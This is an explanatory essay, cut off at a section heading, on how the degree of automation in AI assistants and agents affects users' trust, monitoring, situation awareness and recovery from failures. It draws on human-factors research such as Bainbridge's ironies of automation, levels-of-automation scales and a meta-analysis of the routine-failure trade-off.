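# How the degree of automation in an AI assistant affects trust, engagement and over-reliance

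## Background: assistants that suggest, draft and act

An AI assistant is a program that helps a person with a task by writing text or code, or by taking actions, in response to what the person types or asks for. Some assistants do very little, such as finishing a half-typed word, while others do a whole job and report back when it is done. How much the assistant does affects how fast the work gets done. It may also affect how far users trust the assistant, how closely they check it, how hard they think, what they learn, and whether the result feels like their own work.

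Automation means having a machine do something that a person did before or could do. It usually covers only part of a task, so researchers speak of the degree of automation, meaning how much of the task the machine does, and have devised various scales for it. Human factors is the field that studies how people work with machines and how to design machines that people can work with. Its researchers studied aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms for decades before chatbots existed.

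Most current assistants run on a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Given the words "Thank you for your", the model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, such as "order" or "patience". The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same mechanism can complete a word or write a three-page letter. Developers train the model further to follow instructions and answer questions. The model can still produce false sentences, and these can read as smoothly as true ones.

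An agent is an assistant that plans and takes several steps with tools, without a human command for each step. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the non-profit evaluator METR describes its test agents as a model combined with a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and manages the loop between them. The model writes a request, such as one to look up an order, and the scaffold runs it and returns the result. The model uses that result to write its next request, and the loop repeats until the task is finished or the agent hits a limit on time or text.

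### One refund request, five assistants

Suppose a support worker at an online shop opens a message from a customer whose kettle, bought five weeks ago, has started to leak. The customer wants the money back. The shop takes back unwanted goods within 30 days and faulty goods within 60, so the customer is owed a refund. The worker might have any of these assistants:

1. **Word completion.** The worker types "refu" and the assistant offers "refund". The worker does everything else.
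2. **A suggested next sentence.** After the greeting, the assistant offers "I'm sorry to hear that your kettle is leaking." The worker accepts it or types something different.
3. **A full draft to edit.** The assistant writes the whole reply, including the decision. The worker reads it, changes whatever needs changing, sends it and pays the refund.
4. **A full reply sent on approval.** The finished reply appears above a button, and the assistant sends it once the worker presses the button. The worker still pays the refund.
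5. **An agent.** The assistant reads the account, pays the refund, writes to the customer and afterwards reports to the worker what it did.

If the assistant misapplies the 30-day rule, the mistake can hardly matter with word completion, because the worker makes the decision. A suggested sentence refusing the refund would appear while the worker is writing the reply and has probably just looked up the order. In a full draft, the same refusal is in the second paragraph of a polite, complete letter, and the worker may not have looked up the order. With the approval button, the worker has even less reason to look it up. With the agent, the customer reads the refusal before the worker hears about it.

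The five assistants differ in what they leave for the worker to do, though all could run on the same language model with the same error rate.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what automation leaves for people to do. It covers industrial plants that run under automatic control, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge used "irony" for a situation that turns out the opposite of what one would expect. Designers often see the human operator as unreliable and try to remove that person from the system. But designers make mistakes too, and they can automate only what they know how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody designed as a job, mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

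People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments, going back to 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much either, since people can write down numbers without taking in what they are.

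A deeper problem with monitoring is that the company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet asks the operator to check its work. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, nobody can follow its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, using the same judgement that the company thought inadequate.

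Taking over is also hard because it requires abilities that the automation has stopped the operator from using. Manual skill fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects. Someone who has spent a long time only monitoring may have become inexperienced again, and such an operator cannot easily tell whether the swings on the dial come from the fault or from their own clumsy handling. Knowledge of the plant fades as well, because people retrieve best what they use often, and they build this knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens.

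The operator also needs a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because it happens when something has gone wrong.

Bainbridge adds that the first people to monitor an automated plant are usually its former manual operators, who rely on skills they already have. Their successors will never have learned those skills. So the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on human training. The remedies are modest. Operators can run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator, although simulators cannot include unforeseen faults. Designers can also make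 the automation fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault hides it until it is beyond control.

The paper is five pages long and contains no experiment of its own, but there was already some direct evidence on monitoring. Strauch's *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* cites work by Wickens and Kessel, who found that people detected failures better while controlling a system by hand than while monitoring an automated one.

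But not all the studies that Bainbridge reviews favour manual control. In one, people did better by hand when they had a single thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal but more deeply in an emergency with the aircraft itself, perhaps because the autopilot left them free to think. Without opposing automation, Bainbridge argues that automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder, and that designers who plan for a person to step in also have to plan for that person's skills.

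### From control rooms to office software

Bainbridge was writing after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in the United States. Investigators found that operator errors had contributed to the accident, and Strauch recounts that managers, designers and regulators responded with calls to remove human operators from such systems altogether. Several aircraft accidents in the late 1970s, involving automation that now looks primitive, had raised similar worries in aviation. Strauch counted 1,800 scholarly works citing Bainbridge's paper by November 2016, when self-driving cars were the pressing new case.

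In *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) reviewed three areas where technology plays a critical role and concluded that the technology had become faster and more reliable but Bainbridge's ironies remained. They also found new ironies in cloud computing, where capacity is so cheap that developers can bypass company procedures and end up with less dependable systems. The blog essay *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to white-collar jobs in which language-model agents do the work and a person monitors them, ready to step in.

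This is reasoning by analogy, and a refund desk differs from a chemical plant in important ways. The point about monitoring carries over well enough, because a worker who has approved two hundred good replies in a row is in much the same position as an operator watching a needle that never moves. The point about fading skill seems to carry over too, at least for a worker who no longer reads the refund rules because the assistant applies them.

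Emergency takeover is less of a concern in customer support than in a plant. Operators have to respond to a plant failure right away, but most customers will wait ten minutes, and Bainbridge thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. A support worker who notices the mistake about the kettle can probably fix it, at least if the letter has not gone out.

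Errors in an assistant's writing are hard to notice. An engineer can attach alarms to a plant's temperature and pressure gauges, but no gauge shows that a letter is based on the wrong refund rule, and the letter looks the same either way. Bainbridge's advice that automation should fail obviously is therefore hard to follow when the output is fluent prose. However, the "impossible task" of monitoring the automation may be possible here. A shop might buy an assistant because it is quick and cheap, while an experienced worker still knows the rules better than it does. Checking its replies is then tedious but feasible. It stops being feasible if the assistant becomes better than the worker, or if it takes on work too long for anyone to go through.

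### How long a task an assistant can complete

The standard measure of task length is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a user can receive a day's worth of work in much less than a day.

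METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

At the 27-hour horizon, half of the attempts fail, and that failure rate matters as much as the horizon's length to someone who has to check the work. The user also can't tell from a task's length whether the agent will succeed. METR gives the example of an agent running GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

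METR's tasks are also better defined than most jobs. They come with full instructions, and most have answers that a computer can mark. The models did worse when success was a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

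Figures from inside AI companies suggest that models can handle much longer tasks on benchmarks than in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models can complete with 80% success, as extrapolated from benchmarks, with records of real work at OpenAI and Google. One extrapolation gave 26.7 hours for the best models of September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. Comparing the same models reduces the gap to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

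Yet OpenAI's agents also finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. This is compatible with their reaching 80% success only on much shorter tasks. Performance also varies by type of work. The agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models.

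A current agent may give its user days of work that is often right but sometimes wrong, with little warning when it is wrong. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, so somebody still has to read the output.

A refund reply takes a person a few minutes to write and less time to check. The burden at the support desk comes from volume, because an agent can answer hundreds of customers while the worker reads a handful of its reports. METR would not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, but the person checking the work still has to check a thousand answers. Some users already give agents many long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in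 several sessions at once, and the agents can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still decide which results to pursue.

### Two kinds of experiment

To learn how the degree of automation affects users, researchers compare how people work with different assistants. In a within-subject experiment, each person works under every condition, for example with an assistant that writes a full draft on Monday and an agent on Tuesday. Each person's results can then be compared with their own, though Monday's experience may affect Tuesday's results. A between-subject experiment avoids this problem by having each person work under only one condition, usually assigned at random, but it needs more people because two groups always differ somewhat by chance.

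METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a between-subject pilot that compares two models rather than two degrees of automation. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes (further trains) an AI model, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the other group's eight-hour result. Giving each participant both models in turn would have spoiled the comparison, because they would have started the second session already knowing which parts of the program were slow.

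## What it means for an assistant to do more of the work

An experiment on the degree of automation needs a rule for deciding which of two assistants does more of the work. The five refund assistants are easy to rank, but many others are harder to compare. An assistant that summarises a customer's whole history may do more or less than one that only suggests "refund", depending on what counts as work. Human-factors researchers have worked on such rules since the 1970s, and some now doubt that a general one exists.

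### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale comes from research on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how a person and a computer can share control of a remote vehicle that finds and recovers objects under water. Their scale has ten levels. In outline, and in the wording that later researchers usually give, they are:

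1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out that option if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the option, then acts.
7. It acts, then always tells the person.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
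10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

The approval button for the refund reply is at level 5, and the agent that reports afterwards is at level 7. A reply that goes out after ten minutes unless the worker stops it would be at level 6.

The ten levels measure different things. From level 2 to level 4, the computer offers fewer and fewer options. Levels 5 and 6 are about permission, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told afterwards. MITRE, a US research organisation, describes a shorter scale by Endsley and Kiris that focuses more on who decides. On that scale, the person decides alone, decides with the system's suggestions, agrees to the system's decision, can only veto it, or plays no part.

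Both scales mainly describe choosing and acting. They have no obvious place for an assistant that finds the customer's order or works out which refund rule applies. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They divided a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation. At the refund desk the stages are:

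- gathering information, such as the date of the order and the fault the customer reports
- analysing it, which means working out that a leaking kettle is faulty and that the 60-day rule applies
- choosing an action: a refund, a replacement or a refusal
- carrying it out, by writing and sending the letter and paying the money.

Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, uses an aid that helps pilots avoid collisions to show how the level of automation can vary within a stage. To help a pilot assess the situation, a low-level aid displays all nearby aircraft, while a high-level aid displays only the one likely to be the greatest threat. To help the pilot decide what to do, a low-level aid offers options, such as climbing or turning left, while a high-level aid tells the pilot to climb or even makes the aircraft climb. A designer can set the level for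 each stage separately.

### Joining levels and stages into one measure

To compare experiments from different fields, Wickens and three colleagues joined levels and stages into a single measure, the degree of automation. It rests on three postulates, which hold when everything else is equal:

1. A higher level within a stage is more automation.
2. A later stage is more automation than an earlier one.
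3. It follows that higher levels at more stages are more automation.

The measure is ordinal, which means that it puts assistants in order but gives no distances between them. The five refund assistants look like this:

| Assistant | Gathering information | Analysing it | Choosing an action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word completion | Worker | Worker | Worker | Assistant finishes some words |
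| Suggested sentence | Worker | Worker | Worker | Assistant writes some sentences |
| Full draft | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant suggests, worker decides | Assistant writes, worker sends and pays |
| Reply sent on approval | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant suggests, worker decides | Assistant writes and sends, worker pays |
| Agent | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant writes, sends and pays |

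The assistant's share of the work never decreases down any column of the table, so the order of the rows is reliable. But the table can't show whether the step from a draft to an approval button is bigger than the step from the button to the agent.

Word completion is an awkward case for the postulate that later stages count for more. It helps only with typing, which belongs to the last stage, so the postulate would rank it above a tool that gives the same low level of help with finding the order date. Most people would probably say that the lookup tool does more of the job. Word completion types "refund" without doing any analysis. The postulate makes better sense when an assistant that acts has also done the analysis behind the action, as was typical in the experiments that Wickens and colleagues compared.

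The measure fails altogether when one assistant has a higher level of automation but the other automates a later stage. Suppose assistant A works out by itself that the 60-day rule covers the kettle, and then stops. Assistant B does no analysis but lists the worker's options: refund, replace or refuse. A has a high level of automation at the analysis stage, while B has a low level at the later stage of choosing what to do.

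Ranking A and B requires deciding how much a step in stage is worth compared with a step in level. Suppose a low level scores 1 and a high level scores 3. An assistant's total is its level score plus a weight times its stage number, which is 2 for analysis and 3 for choosing. With a weight of 1, A does more, scoring 5 to B's 4, but with a weight of 3, B does more, scoring 10 to A's 9. The scheme doesn't set the weight, so the comparison has no answer. The team could compare its 18 experiments without setting a weight because none of them contained such a pair.

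### What role the user has left

Levels and stages describe what the machine does. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, focus instead on the user's role. They imagine an agent with a fixed model and tools that is asked to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The developer can build this agent for any of five user roles.

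- As an operator, the user plans and does the work, and the agent helps along the way. It suggests search terms when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report at the click of a button and completes lines of code.
- As a collaborator, the user edits a plan that the agent has drafted, and the two divide the tasks. The user might hand over the reading and keep the data analysis. The user can change anything the agent writes and take over at any time.
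- As a consultant, the user gives advice while the agent leads. The agent asks which areas of the literature to explore further. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to edit its output or take control.
- As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. It picks a format for the report and asks the user to confirm it, whereas an agent with a consultant might ask what the user wants from the report.
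- As an observer, the user can read a log of the agent's activity and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

The refund assistants fit these roles only roughly. Word completion and the suggested sentence leave the worker as an operator, and the approval button makes the worker an approver. A worker given a full draft can change the text as freely as a collaborator, but has no part in planning it. With the agent, the worker is close to an observer, although a real support worker could still write to the customer and fix the mistake. None of the five makes the worker a consultant, as an agent would if it asked whether to offer a replacement first and then carried on by itself.

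Other authors use the same labels differently. Feng and colleagues call the user the consultant, but *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale on which the consultant is an AI that helps only when a person calls on it. The observer's powers also vary, even among authors who have adopted Feng and colleagues' levels. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves, allows the observer only to monitor. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, let the observer intervene. Two products at "level 5" may therefore give their users quite different powers.

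### Autonomy and the reach of tools

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as how far its developers have designed it to operate without the user's involvement. Even a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult the user before every action. They distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency in this sense depends on the agent's tools. "Reach" is a clearer word for it, since psychologists use "sense of agency" for a person's feeling of having caused something. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more reach but less autonomy than an agent that runs all day without supervision but has only a calculator.

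At the refund desk, a worker could use the same approval button for an assistant that only sends letters or for one that also pays refunds. The worker's role would be the same, but a mistake would cost the shop more with the second assistant.

Safin and Balta rate reach on a separate five-level scale. At the lowest level, the system works only with the text it receives. The next four levels allow, in order, local tools with no outside access, read-only access to outside sources, changes that are easy to undo, and changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. They point out that whether an action can be undone does not depend on who authorised it. A refund to the wrong customer is equally hard to recover whether the worker or the system issued it.

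They also think developers should set autonomy and reach together, because a more autonomous agent gives people fewer chances to correct its errors. Their example of a safe combination is an agent that scans new legislation all day and posts briefings to an internal dashboard but can't change any official record. The refund agent has high autonomy and the greatest reach on their scale, the combination they consider hardest to deploy.

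Autonomy is difficult to measure separately from capability. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a set of tasks without any help, then adding more user involvement in each round until it succeeds often enough. The least involvement it needs determines its autonomy level. But one agent may need the user because its developers told it to ask, and another because it isn't good enough to finish alone. The test would give both agents the same level, although only the first agent's level reflects the kind of design decision they have in mind.

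### Share, initiative and approval

People who call one assistant "more automated" than another may mean that it produces a larger share of the output, starts helping without a request, or needs less approval. Among the refund assistants, the share rises as the need for approval falls, which is partly why ranking them from less to more automated seems natural. In other cases, a larger share does not go with less need for approval.

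A full draft that the worker requests makes up far more of the reply than a single sentence that the assistant suggests unasked, but the assistant takes the initiative only with the sentence. Approval is the same for both, since neither goes out until the worker sends it. Feng and colleagues allow unrequested suggestions even at their lowest level, as long as the agent waits for approval before acting on them. The scale in *Defining AI Agents* that includes the AI consultant makes initiative part of the definition, so an assistant that interrupts would not belong at the consultant level.

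Whether an assistant acts without being asked could easily matter to the user. An unrequested sentence may arrive before the user has decided anything, while someone who asks for a draft has at least chosen when to get it. If researchers compared an assistant that offers sentences unasked with one that writes drafts on request, both who initiates the help and how much of the work the assistant does would differ, so they couldn't tell which had affected the users.

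Autocorrect is harder to place. It changes only a letter or two, so it is close to word completion in how much of the text it produces, but it starts by itself and, like the agent, acts without asking.

A summary and a recommendation belong to different stages of the work. Half a page on the order, the fault and the shop's rules is analysis, while the single word "refund" is a suggested choice. The summary is much longer, but the recommendation covers the part of the job that the customer cares about. If the assistant wrote the whole summary itself but offers "refund" only as one of several options, the two are another pair that cannot be ranked by degree of automation.

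It can be hard to separate summarizing facts from recommending a decision. Suppose the summary reads "Bought 35 days ago. Returns accepted within 30 days." Both statements are true under the shop's rule for unwanted goods, and neither recommends anything. But the summary leaves out the 60-day rule for faulty goods, so a busy worker will probably refuse the refund. The worker formally made the decision, but the assistant largely determined it by choosing which facts to include.

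Approval can be a formality as well. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that can do so only after a user approves. The two are at different levels, but their risks are similar if the second agent needs only one simple approval. A scale can show that a person has to approve, but not whether the person thinks before approving.

### The dispute over levels

The argument over whether levels of automation are useful peaked in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. The engineer David Kaber opened the issue with an article on the weaknesses of the levels. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber noted complaints that designers should not use some of the levels, that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome, and that they address the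 wrong design question. Kaber wanted to repair the framework by describing in much more detail how people respond at each level.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, replied that more detail would not help because the concept is probably faulty. They found little support for the levels' predictions in experiments with expert operators, including their own in a nuclear plant simulator. They also argued that complex systems don't have a single level. An industrial plant contains many protections, controllers and programs that work together, so placing the whole plant at one point on a scale is guesswork.

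Jamieson and Skraaning's best evidence comes from airlines. They quote a report by the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which advised the US aviation regulator and analysed safety and operational data on how pilots use automation to manage an aircraft's flight path. The group reports that several airlines began with a strict hierarchy of automation levels but concluded, after using it in training and in flight, that it assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist". Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, in combinations that have no natural order. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

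The old policies also had a practical drawback. ACT ARC's *Recommendation 16-10*, a follow-up on the same problem, repeats the group's finding that policies had focused on the automated systems or on specified levels, when they should have treated automation as a tool for managing the flight path.

Jamieson and Skraaning describe a similar lack of enthusiasm among oil-drilling engineers. At a 2014 workshop, a software architect from the oilfield company Schlumberger presented two well-known scales that a technical group had been reviewing over five or six meetings. The architect asked whether anyone in the room found them useful, and nobody said yes.

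The car industry has adopted a standard with six levels of automation, from 0 for fully manual to 5 for fully automated. In *Enough Fluff*, Kaliardos (2022) worked out how much this standard leaves out. It involves three main driving functions: speed, steering, and responding to objects and events. Each has a normal and a fallback mode, which makes six. Each of those may or may not involve judging whether conditions such as the weather are suitable, which makes 12, and separating decisions from actions makes 24. If a designer could give each of the 24 to either the driver or the car, there would be more than 16 million arrangements. Most would be absurd, but six levels can't distinguish many of the sensible ones. Kaliardos, who works for the US aviation regulator, accepts that levels can describe a general trend but thinks they hide too much to be used in approving aircraft.

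Jamieson and Skraaning argue that replacing the single ladder of automation levels with several, perhaps one for each stage or function, creates a different problem. The more closely a scheme fits one system, the less it helps a designer who wants a general prediction about a new one.

An AI assistant, like a cockpit, can easily end up automating some parts of a job more than others. A support product might let the worker switch on sentence suggestions, automatic replies to routine questions and automatic refunds for small amounts, each with its own setting. One worker may allow automatic refunds but write every letter themselves, while another does the reverse. Which of them uses the more automated assistant depends on the part of the job being compared.

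According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber wanted to keep levels of automation anyway because they are handy and are the best thing human-factors researchers can currently offer designers, who shouldn't lose them before a replacement exists. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that a model that predicts poorly isn't very handy, and that keeping it gets in the way of finding a better one.

Kaber (2019) later gave levels of automation a more limited role in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, which reviews the replies in the special issue and arranges the methods by when they are used in the life of a system. Designers use the original levels in the concept phase, when they list feasible ways to divide the work between people and machines and make a first projection of the results. Methods that examine how people and machines depend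 on each other come later, during detailed design and prototype testing.

Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that both simplifying and elaborating the degree-of-automation model can meet some of Kaber's concerns. The collision-avoidance example simplifies the model to two stages with two levels each. A designer only has to ask whether the aid assesses the situation or helps with the decision, and how much it leaves to the pilot. Even in this small grid, nobody can rank displaying only the most threatening aircraft, which is a high level at the earlier stage, against offering two manoeuvres, which is a low level at the later one. But the grid does distinguish telling people what is happening from telling them what to do, and a designer can use that distinction without a finer scale.

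Sheridan, who helped introduce levels of automation, seems to take the modest view of them. Canellas and Haga (2020) quote him as saying that levels were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation".

The critics are right about whole cockpits and whole products, and the airlines' experience is good evidence that levels of automation make poor instructions. But a researcher comparing two assistants on the same task only needs to know which is more automated. One is more automated if it does at least as much as the other at every stage and more at one, as the approval button does compared with the full draft. This ranking doesn't answer Jamieson and Skraaning's complaint about prediction, because one assistant can be more automated than another and still affect users the same way.

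## Better results when automation works, worse recovery when it fails

The best-known prediction about the degree of automation is that more automation improves results while it works and worsens human performance when it fails. Researchers call this the routine-failure trade-off, or the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Bainbridge had already argued that automation leaves people badly prepared to take over. The trade-off adds that both the routine benefit and the harm during failures grow with every increase in automation.

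### The argument step by step

The argument's first claim is that more automation improves routine results and reduces workload, the effort a task demands of a person. Both effects are to be expected, because companies seldom keep a machine that does worse than unaided people, and the more the machine does, the less is left for the person. But automation can create work. A support worker who no longer writes replies may have to read the agent's reports and answer its questions. If that takes as much effort as writing did, the worker has no spare attention and the rest of the argument doesn't apply.

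The next claim is that people spend the freed attention on something else. According to Wickens, people look less at a process when more of it is automated, but this is partly their choice. A worker who no longer has to type a reply could use the time to read the customer's message twice. Whether the worker does so probably depends on what else needs doing, and at a support desk other customers are usually waiting. For driving, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that earlier studies disagreed about whether partial automation lowers drivers' workload and whether it makes them look away from the road more.

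Paying attention elsewhere is supposed to reduce situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening in the task, what it means and what will happen next. These are the three levels of the engineer Mica Endsley's model, labelled perception, understanding and prediction in slides from a 2021 National Academies event. At the refund desk, a worker with good awareness has seen that the kettle is 35 days old, understands that the fault brings it under the 60-day rule, and expects a complaint if the shop refuses.

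Wickens thinks automation harms the first two levels in different ways. People stop looking, so they don't notice when something is wrong. They also understand less, partly because many systems don't show what they are doing or why, and partly because people remember what they produce themselves better than what they are given (the generation effect). But automation might also raise awareness. A busy worker could easily be better informed by a tool that puts the order date, the fault and both refund rules on one screen than by searching three databases.

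Finally, people with poor awareness are expected to recover badly when the automation fails. Wickens warns that awareness and recovery may decline together without one causing the other. Loss of skill would also make recovery worse, since someone who has forgotten long division is stuck when the calculator breaks, however closely they were watching it. Poor awareness does less harm if the person has time to catch up. Wickens adds that recovery is worst the first time the automation fails, because nobody is expecting it.

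### Eighteen experiments combined

The main evidence for the trade-off is a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of separate studies) by the team that devised the degree-of-automation measure. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) report in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis supported the trade-off but included few professionals in realistic settings.

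Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team worked with ranks. For each experiment, it ranked the conditions from least to most automated, with manual work at zero. It then ranked the same conditions on each outcome, such as routine performance. It gave two conditions different ranks on an outcome only if the difference between them was statistically significant, and otherwise treated them as tied.

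Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. It takes the number of pairs of conditions that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. A tau of 1 means that the rankings agree completely, −1 that one is the reverse of the other, and 0 that there is no overall tendency either way. Suppose an experiment compares assistants with low, medium and high automation. If users do significantly better with each step up, all three pairs agree and tau is 1. If users do best with the high one but equally well with the other two, two pairs agree and one is tied, so tau is two-thirds, or 0.82 with the usual correction for ties.

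The team averaged the taus for each outcome and tested whether the average differed from zero in the predicted direction. The p-value is the probability of getting an average at least that far from zero in that direction if the degree of automation made no difference.

| Outcome with more automation | Experiments | Mean tau | p-value | Results of single experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 | 12 better, 3 no difference, 1 worse |
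| Performance on return to manual work | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 | 5 worse, 4 not worse |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 | 6 lower, 4 no difference, 2 higher |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 | 5 lower, 4 no difference, 2 higher |

The benefit to routine performance is well supported, but the evidence for the other three results is much weaker. The workload result just misses the conventional significance threshold of 0.05, and the awareness result only just meets it. The tests were one-sided, which is defensible because the team had predicted the directions of the effects. Two-sided tests would double the p-values and leave only routine performance below 0.05.

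Eight of the nine experiments that measured both kinds of performance had a higher tau for routine work than for return to manual work, and the ninth had zero for both. This pattern alone doesn't establish the trade-off, because it would also appear if automation helped in routine work and made no difference after a failure. For the trade-off to hold, performance after a failure must get worse, and only five of the nine experiments found that.

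Eight experiments also reported how well people did on a second task alongside the automated one. In three of them, people did better on the second task when the first was more automated. In the other five, the degree of automation made no difference.

Tau measures how consistent a trend is, not how large, so the table doesn't show how much performance people lost. A 2% improvement and a 40% improvement get the same rank if both are significant. A small experiment that misses a real difference counts as a tie, which pulls the average towards zero, so the true trends could be more consistent than the table suggests.

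### The boundary at choosing an action

Performance after a return to manual work may not decline evenly as automation increases. Six of the experiments compared a system that only gathered or analysed information with one that also helped to choose the action. In these six, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return to manual work, compared with −0.34 for return to manual work across all the experiments.

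The team attributes this to the generation effect. A support worker who reads "35 days old, faulty, 60-day rule applies" has to connect those facts to decide what to do, while one who reads "Refund" can just press the button. If the assistant then goes offline or gets the next case wrong, the worker who has been making the decisions knows more about how to make one.

This makes sense, but the figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it appears. Only two of the six experiments measured return to manual work, and members of the same team ran both. The team also found the boundary after the fact, while looking for what might explain the variation in results. It also checked participants' expertise, the number of tasks and the type of display, none of which made a clear difference. When researchers try several explanations on 18 experiments, one may fit by chance. The boundary is a good hypothesis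 to test in new experiments, but two experiments aren't enough to establish it.

### When the automation gives wrong guidance

Researchers usually test the return to manual work by stopping the automation and having the person carry on without it. Wickens describes two experiments in which the aid kept running but was wrong.

In one study, participants steered a simulated robot arm past hazards to a target. The task is difficult because the operator has to combine the views from three cameras, and astronauts train for a long time to do it. Participants steered by hand, steered with the help of an orange line that showed the correct path, or used an autopilot that followed the line. After hours of practice, they completed six runs in which the automation worked perfectly. On the seventh run, the automation used the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table, and the warning that should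 have sounded near a hazard also failed. People working by hand also received wrong coordinates, so everyone faced the same error.

In the first six runs, the arm moved faster and more accurately with more automation. On the seventh, when the automation was wrong, people using the autopilot did worst, as measured by collisions with the table and entries into forbidden zones. The line alone gave some of the routine benefit and did very little harm when it was wrong. This fits the proposed boundary between informing the operator, as the line does, and acting, as the autopilot does.

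The other experiment had 48 participants with experience of air traffic control. An aid recommended how to keep two aircraft apart, for example by having one climb. After a long run of good advice, it recommended a move that would send the aircraft towards a third one. Participants resolved fewer conflicts on this first failure than they had when the advice was correct. Half of them had an extra display that showed the aircraft from the side, so they could see the altitudes. The drop was much smaller in this group, which also correctly answered more questions about the state of the airspace.

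Wickens calls this kind of display transparency and thinks it may be a "free lunch" that keeps the routine benefits of automation while removing much of the harm from its failures. But the experiment never made a less automated aid fail, so its results don't establish whether the higher degree of automation caused the drop. Transparency may also stop working as automation takes over more. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found benefits from transparency in automation that controls single components, but failed to replicate them in automation that carries out procedures, which is closer to what an agent does.

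### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

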